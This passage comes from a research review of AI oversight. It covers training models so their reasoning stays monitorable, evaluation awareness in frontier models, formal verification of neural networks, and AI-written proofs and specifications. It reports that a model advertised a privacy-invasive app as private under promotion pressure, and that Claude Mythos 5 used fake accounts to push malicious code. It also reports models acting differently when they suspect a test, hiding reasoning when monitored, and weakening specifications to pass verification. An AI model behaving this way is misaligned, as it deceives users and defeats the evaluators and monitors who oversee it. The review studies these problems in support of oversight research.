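| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.5 → 74.3 | 68.3 → 68.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 45.8 → 76.3 | 36.6 → 61.6 |

Across three models, three monitors and three training methods, the higher score improved in all 27 combinations and the lower score in 26, though some gains were tiny. Model size predicted starting scores poorly. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model started with about the same score as the 4-billion-parameter one, and the much larger Mistral model started far lower than either.

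The choice of monitor also made a large difference. Before any training, the reasoning of Qwen3.5-4B scored 60, 69 and 76 with the three monitors. Xiong and colleagues describe monitorability as a property of the model being monitored, independent of the monitor's ability, but these results show that at least the measured score depends on both the model and the monitor. A developer that reports lower monitorability for a new model should therefore say whether it used the same monitor as before.

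In one example prompt, the model is marketing an app as privacy-friendly although the app collects user data, and the model's own promotion may depend on downloads. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its reasoning that it would refuse to deceive people for downloads, then advertised the app's privacy anyway. After training by any of the three methods, it still advertised the app's privacy, but it cited the pressure to win downloads or promotion in its reasoning. Before training, two monitors detected the influence of this pressure in none of four readings, and a third detected it in one. After training, all three detected it every time.

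The model had become easier to catch but no more honest with customers. The reinforcement learning method gives 4 points for doing what the pressure encourages and saying so, 0 for doing neither, and −2 when the reasoning and the action disagree. In the training tasks about deception, it therefore rewards a model more for deceiving openly than for staying honest. Fu and colleagues also didn't test the trained models under instructions to hide their reasons, so the gains might not hold in the cases where people most need them.

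Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples. It rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The technical measure is mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces one's uncertainty about what the model will produce:

information = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

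The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor: one by compressing the reasoning, one by training the model against a monitor, and one by training it on invented documents. In models without such damage, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses. The method's training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. But reasoning can help predict an answer without revealing the motive behind it. For example, a model that writes "I will recommend this supplier" makes its recommendation predictable without disclosing that it was offered a bribe.

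These experiments show that monitorability doesn't have to fall whenever capability rises. But they used models far smaller than Astra, and none shows whether the improvement would last through the large-scale reinforcement learning that a frontier model receives, or how much it would reduce performance.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, which is a problem for testing before release. Researchers can look for this evaluation awareness by counting the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, or by training a probe on its activations to separate test prompts from real ones.

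*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) used probes to study 15 open models from four families, with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. The probes separated test prompts from real-use prompts more clearly in larger models, and the improvement roughly followed a power law. But this distinction may be just one of many concepts that become easier for probes to read as models grow, and a probe can find it whether or not the model acts on it.

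Frontier models now mention evaluation and monitoring in their reasoning. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon noted in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, not how often it concluded that it was or behaved differently as a result. The figure also doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real work. If the same thought appeared in 96% of ordinary tasks, it would carry no information about which tasks were tests. Measuring awareness as an ability would also require the rate in real use, just as evaluating a monitor requires its false alarm rate.

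Anthropic's own measure comes closer to measuring the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The scores depend on interpretability tools that can produce false readings, but the direction of the results agrees with AISI's findings.

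A little arithmetic shows why this weakens behavioural tests. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model treats the situation as a test:

observed misbehaviour = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

The audit scores of Anthropic's larger models are improving, but the largest also showed the most evaluation awareness, so the scores may overstate how much behaviour in real use has improved. For example, a model might misbehave 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of the tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 5% of runs. If its successor suspects 90% of them and is otherwise identical, they will see it in 1%. Misbehaviour will seem to have fallen by four fifths, although the two models behave identically in real use.

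The evaluators can't fix this by keeping only the runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test. If *a* is 90%, only a hundred of every thousand runs remain, with about ten cases of misbehaviour. Those runs are also not a random sample, because their scenarios seemed real to the model and may be unusually simple or unusually realistic.

A disagreement between AISI and Anthropic shows that this difficulty arises in practice. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when the two organisations investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from models recognising the evaluation. Good behaviour in the test fits both explanations, but only better training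 would give reason to expect the same behaviour in real use.

A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't undermine the test if it would behave the same way without it. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. cheema objects that Anthropic has reported how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test but has barely estimated how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious, because a model that believes nothing is at stake might take fewer precautions instead of more.

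Readable reasoning has been one of the main ways to notice this problem. Korbak and colleagues list this among the uses of reasoning text, since evaluators who see a model write down its suspicion know not to take its good behaviour at face value. If a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down, its suspicion may not appear in the text, and evaluators would have to look for it in the activations. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, consider methods for doing this a promising backstop. Some developers already use simple probes in their products, but the more advanced techniques aren't yet mature enough to make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

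## Can large neural networks be formally verified?

A model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test. A proof about the network would avoid this problem because it covers every input in a stated set, whether or not the model would recognise that input as a test. So far, researchers have proved narrow properties of networks thousands of times smaller than a frontier language model. Even a much faster method wouldn't let them prove that a language model is harmless or honest, because nobody can yet define those properties mathematically.

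### What researchers prove about a network

Most of this research concerns image classifiers and a property called local robustness, which means that slightly changing an image doesn't change its label. For an image x and a permitted change e, the specification is:

for every x′ with |x′(i) − x(i)| ≤ e at every position i, label(x′) = label(x)

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, consists of 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255. If e is two steps on this scale, each value has up to five settings, which gives up to 5^3072, or about 10^2147, versions of the image. That is too many to test one by one, but a proof can cover them all at once.

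This guarantee is modest because it covers only images close to one particular image, and a network could satisfy it by giving them all the same wrong label. Broader guarantees are possible when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

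### Why exact checking is hard

These networks consist of ReLU units, each of which is either on (passing along a weighted sum of its inputs) or off (outputting zero because the sum is negative). Fixing the state of every unit makes the whole network a linear function, and standard methods can then check the property quickly. But n units have 2^n combinations of states, so each collision-avoidance network, with 300 units, has about 2 × 10^90.

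Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks built from random logical formulas. Each network can produce a certain output only if some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula. A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

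NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks can be much easier to verify. The original attempts to verify the collision-avoidance networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 problems about these networks, each with a limit of about two minutes. The networks hadn't changed, so the improvement came from better tools and hardware.

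### Bounds and splitting

A tool can avoid examining every combination by calculating a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, starts with the range of each input and works through the network layer by layer. For the lower end of a weighted sum's range, it uses the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight. For the upper end, it does the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero. If the final ranges satisfy the specification, the tool has proved the property.

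Interval arithmetic takes little more work than running the network twice, but the ranges it produces can be far too wide. Suppose two units both receive an input x between 0 and 1 and pass it on unchanged, and the next step subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always x − x = 0. Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each unit, [0, 1], so it calculates the lowest result as 0 − 1 and the highest as 1 − 0, giving [−1, 1].

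Now add 1, so that the interval starts at 0 again, and feed the result into another layer of the same kind. The calculated width doubles each time, although the true output never varies:

| Layers | True output after the shift | Calculated interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [0, 2] | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | [0, 4] | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | [0, 8] | 8 |
| 10 | 512 | [0, 1,024] | 1,024 |

Better tools record each unit's value as a formula in terms of the input. The subtraction then becomes x − x, and the error disappears. But a formula of this kind is exact only if the unit stays on or stays off over the whole range. If its sum z could be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the tool has to replace the bent ReLU function with straight lines, such as this upper bound:

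ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

For l = −1 and u = 1, the bound at z = 0 is 0.5, but the true value is 0. Such errors can add up over many layers until the bounds are useless.

Branch and bound deals with this by dividing the problem:

1. Calculate bounds on the output. If they satisfy the specification, the property is proved.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample. If there is one, the property is false.
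3. If neither step gives an answer, split the problem in two, either by halving the range of an input or by treating one unit first as on and then as off. Repeat the procedure for each half.

For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for an input x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic puts each unit in [0, 1] and the sum in [0, 2], which is too loose to prove this. If we split the input range at zero, one unit outputs 0 in each half, so the sum stays in [0, 1] and the property is proved. One split was enough here, but if every case needs another split, thirty rounds produce about a billion cases.

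### How large the verified networks are

The winner of the 2026 competition, a tool called α,β-CROWN, combines these formula-based bounds with branch and bound. The sizes of the networks vary enormously, as do its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
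| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Current language models are far larger. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the head of an alignment research group, mentions models with trillions of parameters, and a model with one trillion would be more than 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16. The VGGNet16 benchmark dates from 2022, so the competition's largest network hasn't grown in four years. The number of teams has grown, with eleven in 2026 compared with eight in the 2025 edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

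The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformer benchmark, by contrast, excludes problems that a simple method could already solve. Attention in transformers is also harder to bound than a ReLU, because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties. This may be weak evidence of its ability, because the benchmark's creators had also removed most problems with known counterexamples. A program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, even the winning tool received a penalty on one of 60 problems. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

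One of the new benchmarks comes close to a controlled comparison of sizes. It includes ordinary and wider versions of the same network, with the same type of training. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the tool proves robustness:

| Dataset and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
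| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Ordinary | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Ordinary | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Ordinary | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The wide networks were always slightly more accurate, but in two of the three pairs the tool ran out of time on them about twice as often. In the first pair, certified accuracy was almost six points lower for the wide network. The tool clearly proved less of that network's robustness in the time allowed, but the network itself may be no less robust. If every timed-out case turned out to be robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary network.

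### Getting closer to language

The competition also includes small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains several paraphrases of a sentence. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, with proofs for 418 and counterexamples for 662. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the box.

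In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. One question was whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers representing the words change slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer as detecting repeated names. For very small changes, the method proved that one head's focus was stable in all 60 prompts, but it could prove this for the other head in only one prompt.

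However, the main experiments allowed at most about 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a word into its nearest neighbour, so the results don't cover replacing even one word. The bounds for the whole network also rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so they aren't strictly proven. On a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per example.

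### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. Changing the original image slightly produces a distribution of noisy copies that mostly overlaps the old one, so the share of copies given each label can't change much.

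Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this precise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the winning label, which must be above one half. The winning label then stays the same for every image within this distance:

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is 0.64. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

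The method only needs to run the network, so it works on any architecture of any size, provided there is enough compute for thousands of runs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images from ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs, against changes up to a distance of 0.5. A change of that size could shift one colour value by half its range, or shift all 150,528 values in a typical input by only a third of a step each on the 0–255 scale.

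The method gives up certainty because p can't be known exactly and has to be estimated from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives r = 1.23. If all of 10,000 copies agree, r rises only to 1.60. Each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and it applies to the vote among noisy copies, not to the original network, which may be more accurate without the noise.

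Some tools in the 2026 competition offer another statistical method, conformal prediction. It also handles larger networks but guarantees its results only with a certain probability. Neither approach determines what counts as a safe response from a language model.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

Ordinary verifiers use a network's weights but have no information about the algorithm those weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding the algorithm makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

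These models pay more attention to larger numbers, multiplying attention by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number that receives the most attention. The goal was to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, which is a stronger kind of guarantee than local robustness. There are only 64^4, or about 17 million, inputs, so one can also prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. That gives a baseline for the shorter proofs:

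| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Also group cases and bound them together | 70.2% | 2^21 |

The second method uses about four million times less computation than the first. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right when all the remaining positions hold one smaller number, and also when they all hold another, it is right when they hold a mixture. The third method avoids checking even these sequences one by one. Small numbers receive little attention, so it uses a worst-case bound on their effect. This makes the guarantee weaker, although the models' accuracy is unchanged.

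Part of the loss has the same cause as the error in the interval example. To save time, the proof bounds two terms separately even though both depend on the same number, so it may combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced the error by moving the average effect of the shared number into one term and bounding only what was left. Without this step, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

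Proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees when the explanation they were based on matched the model better, so proofs are a useful test of an explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used this test on models that had learned to combine two rearrangements of objects into a single rearrangement. Its new explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter guarantees than earlier explanations did.

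The method has not yet reached realistic models. The main obstacle is small unexplained errors, which a proof must assume combine in the worst possible way, even if they nearly cancel in practice. In one attempt, simplifying several of the model's weight tables separately produced an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later extended the approach to networks with ReLU layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could, in principle, build such a proof from a learned dictionary of features, but there too, extra error arises when several features affect the same neuron.

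### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for something weaker than a proof. It wants to analyse a model's computation to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic. If a model fails once in a billion uses, testers would need about a billion runs to expect a single failure. By analysing the model's weights, researchers might detect the danger without observing a failure.

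ARC's methods estimate typical behaviour instead of the worst case. In the subtraction example, a simple estimate would treat the two units as independent. The estimated spread would then grow by a factor of √2 per layer, or 32 over ten layers, compared with 1,024 for the intervals. This is still wrong, since the true spread is zero, but the estimate becomes exact once it accounts for the units being identical. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate fails, there is a structural reason that researchers can find and add to the estimate.

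ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns networks with random weights. It is that every architecture has an estimate of this kind that does at least as well, on average, as running the network on random inputs. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has a method that beats sampling. It tracks the mean, variance and finer details of the activation distribution, layer by layer.

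Trained networks are much harder because training fills them with structure. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into a better estimate. The structure might also be hidden in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no practical inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training.

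*Returning to ARC* gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. According to the essay, trained networks very likely have good explanations, but the chance that finding them is feasible is less than 50%. It adds that if the approach fails, this has a good chance of becoming clear within 6 to 12 months.

### The missing specification

Even if someone solved all these problems and could prove any true statement about a trillion-parameter model, they would still need a precise statement to prove. Local robustness is easy to state because it compares a network's answers with each other, so no one has to specify which answer is right. Collision avoidance is easy to state because distance and speed are numbers. Harmlessness is harder to state because it is neither a comparison between answers nor a numerical quantity.

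Defining harmless text as text without certain words would still allow a model to give dangerous instructions. If a second network classified the text instead, the proof would show only that this network labels the text harmless, and the label can be wrong. The definition would also have to cover who is asking and what happens next, because the same answer about the dose of a medicine might help a nurse and harm someone who is suicidal.

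Honesty is no easier to specify, because the specification would have to identify a model's beliefs in its activations and compare them with its statements. A probe could identify the beliefs approximately, but a proof about the probe's output would inherit the probe's mistakes.

The same ARC overview lists a target for alignment among the things the group needs. This target would be a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. The author considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. A particular difficulty is distinguishing between making the world better and making the user believe it is better.

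Some rules for language models are precise, such as never revealing a certain password in plain text. But ordinary software can check each output for the password before anyone sees it, so there is little need to prove that the network follows the rule. Proof would be most valuable for properties that can't be checked this way, but generally nobody can define those properties.

### Which limits AI could ease

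AI can already help build verification tools. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, vibecheck, was written in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, whose methods go back years. AI could also search for tighter bounds, find the explanations that compact proofs require, or design networks that are easier to verify.

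It can't remove the worst case unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt, but it might find methods that work on the networks people actually use. It also can't prove that a network has a property it lacks. If some prompt makes a model give dangerous instructions, the developer has to fix the model before anyone can prove that it never gives them.

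AI could help with the specification by proposing definitions of harm and finding cases where they fail. Someone would still have to decide whether a definition captures what people want.

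## Does AI's skill at proof make AI-written work easier to verify?

Proving things about a large neural network is mostly out of reach, but people can verify what the network produces. An ordinary program is much easier to reason about than the AI that wrote it, and a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step. AI has become very good at writing such proofs, so it is getting much easier to show that a piece of work meets its specification. But judging whether the specification is right is not clearly getting easier, and very little software comes with a proof.

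### How a proof checker works

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding out whether 8,051 is prime takes some effort, but once someone suggests 83 × 97, anyone can multiply them and see that it isn't. The check works no matter who suggested the factors or how they found them.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics and software, lets people check long proofs without having to trust the author. Every step of a Lean proof has to follow by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. A small program called the kernel, which people do have to trust, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps in long proofs with plausible filler. The kernel would reject filler that a tired referee might miss.

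An author could still cheat with a proof that passes the kernel's check, by replacing the theorem with an easier one, leaving a gap marked with Lean's placeholder "sorry", or adding an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI prover that guards against all three. The statement is fixed before the prover starts, and a separate program rejects any proof that has gaps or uses axioms outside an approved list. The guarantee then depends only on the statement, the approved axioms and the kernel.

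The list of axioms a proof depends on matters in practice. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security firm found with the help of GPT-5.6. When asked for a piece of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while its compiled code gave the whole text. Anything can be "proved" from a contradiction like this, and Lean accepted a few nonsensical lines as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was sound, but the false proof used a feature that lets compiled code settle a step, which showed up in the list as an extra axiom. Lean's developers finished fixing the problem within five days. As models get better at finding bugs, they may find more of this kind, which is a good reason to check important proofs with more than one kernel.

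### Proofs too long for people to check

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer found a serious gap that took Wiles a year to repair. Mathematicians expected to need years to translate the proof into Lean. In 2026, dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents translated it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

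According to Anthropic's technical account, the only Lean that people wrote was the goal, which is one line long. A separate program confirmed that this line matches the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The agents wrote all the intermediate definitions and statements. Some of those could be odd or badly named, but that wouldn't make the final theorem false, because its statement doesn't depend on them. To know what has been proved, a reader only has to understand the goal, since Lean's kernel checks the other 13 million lines.

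The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was a bigger job. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors this exposed in the published work were minor, but 34 departures from the record were noteworthy. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem had a flaw, and that their proof takes another route. Experts had relied on this literature for decades, so the check added to what they knew.

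The statement of the classification is also harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. It lists 26 exceptional groups and 18 infinite families, and a mistake in any of their definitions could change what the theorem means.

In mathematics, AI produces more purported proofs than referees can read, but it also helps with the tools for checking them. Anthropic suggests that machine-checked versions may be the only feasible way to keep up.

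### Proofs about programs

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. For a function that removes item k from a list, the precondition is that the list has an item k. The postcondition is that the result is one item shorter, with the items before k unchanged and the items after it moved one place toward the front.

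In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof, usually allowing five attempts. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps. The tasks also differed between languages, so the gaps don't measure language difficulty alone.

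*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a set of 189 Lean tasks. The best general model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and good specifications for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9% when given one attempt. By October 2026, the prover that Ganguly and colleagues built around a Claude model had settled all 189 by proving or disproving each statement.

VeriContest, a benchmark of competitive programming problems in Rust, went the same way within months. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give both the original scores, from May 2026, and their own:

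| Task | GPT-5.5, one attempt, May 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write code from a description | 92.18% | Not attempted |
| Write a specification from a description | 48.31% | Not attempted |
| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.95% | 100% |
| All three from the description | 5.29% | Not attempted |

The two proof scores aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had to satisfy Verus with a single answer. Opus 5.5 wrote Lean proofs, could test drafts without limit, and could submit each proof up to 40 times, although 71% passed on the first submission. Some of the gain comes from this difference in setup, but some also comes from newer models. Serbanuta and colleagues ran several models in the same setup on ten of the theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts, while Haiku 5.5 proved eight of the ten at its lowest effort setting and all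 ten at every other setting. Ten theorems is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Proofs have also become cheap. The median cost was $1.20, and all 1,325 theorems together cost $1,792.

Some tasks are still hard for AI provers. Ganguly and colleagues translated Rust solutions to programming problems into Lean and had an AI write new statements about them. Proofs of these statements must handle details such as numbers too large for the computer's fixed-size integers. With 30 minutes per statement, the prover that had settled all of VERINA proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts between input and output. Some of the unproved statements may be false, so the prover's success rate on true ones could be higher.

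### A proof of the wrong thing

A sorting program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct if the specification requires only that the output r be in order:

r(i) ≤ r(i + 1) for every position i that has a next item

The kernel rightly accepts the proof, because an empty list has no items out of order. To rule this program out, the specification has to mention the input list, s, as well. The missing clause is that every value appears as often in the output as in the input:

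count(v, r) = count(v, s) for every value v

Weaker clauses leave room for other wrong programs. These are some possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Program | Output | In order | Same length | Same set of values | Same counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | [ ] | Yes | No | No | No |
| Returns zeros | [0, 0, 0] | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drops repeats | [1, 3] | Yes | No | Yes | No |
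| Repeats the wrong item | [1, 1, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sorts | [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth program would pass even if the specification required the output to be in order and to have the same length and the same set of values as the input. If the specification instead requires the output to be in order and to contain each value as many times as the input does, only one output is possible for each input, so any program that meets it sorts correctly.

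A program proved to sort a list correctly might still be too slow to use. It could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, so this could take up to 77 years at a billion per second. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. Only 6 of the 52 passed the problems' original tests. Another 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. The proofs hadn't covered running time or memory use.

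### Do AI-written specifications say what people meant?

Even careful people can easily get specifications wrong. At least two of VERINA's authors reviewed every task, yet *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) found counterexamples to 23 of the 189, about one in eight. A prover from the company Harmonic also refuted 23. As Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* explains, a refutation means that either the code or the specification is wrong. Tools that write proofs can thus expose some bad specifications, but only those that conflict with the code, so they would miss the one for the empty-list program, which the code satisfies.

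The share of programs that a verifier accepts can be almost meaningless on its own. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a published method for generating code through Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one benchmark, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved a few general properties, such as that the programs would finish, but not that their answers were right. The published prompt contained an example without a postcondition, so this result reflects the method more than the model's ability.

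Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. On two Rust benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were correct, the specifications for those failed programs allowed wrong answers.

Researchers grade a specification directly by checking that it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Studies that check only whether it accepts correct outputs can be too generous, since a specification that accepts everything would get full marks. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), adding cases that a specification should reject lowered the success rate of GPT-5.3-Codex from 77% to 58%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 59% to 51% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 82% to 78%. *VeriScale* (2026) found that tougher tests on VERINA's tasks reduced code scores by about 11% and specification scores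 by about 24% in relative terms, so the original tests had overstated the quality of models' specifications more than that of their code.

An AI can review the specification, but it makes mistakes too. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications in *Verus-SpecGym*, it approved 49 of 191 incorrect ones. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) try to make such reviews more independent. One model translates the formal specification back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the two. The faulty sorting specification might come back as "returns a list in increasing order", which makes it easier to notice that the specification doesn't constrain the list's contents.

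A model that writes its own specifications and is rewarded for verified programs could improve its score by making the specifications weaker. Ganguly and colleagues avoid this by having one agent write the statement before another tries to prove it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests for a related problem by giving a model a requirement and a faulty program without mentioning the fault. The program should fail verification if the model bases its specification on the requirement, but it may pass if the model fits the specification to the program.

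Proof scores have risen steeply, but it is unclear whether specification scores have too. The 52.3% for o3 and the 48.31% for GPT-5.5 come from different benchmarks, and neither model is current. Serbanuta and colleagues' perfect result doesn't settle the question, because they started from specifications that experts had already reviewed. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the gap between what users intend and what specifications require the bottleneck for reliable AI-written code, and the evidence supports that claim for small programs.

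### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to the effects an AI has on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes systems with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, which may be probabilistic, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

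An invented example shows how much depends on that last condition. A warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and must stop before it reaches a person standing in its path. With speed v and braking power a, its stopping distance is:

distance = v² / (2a)

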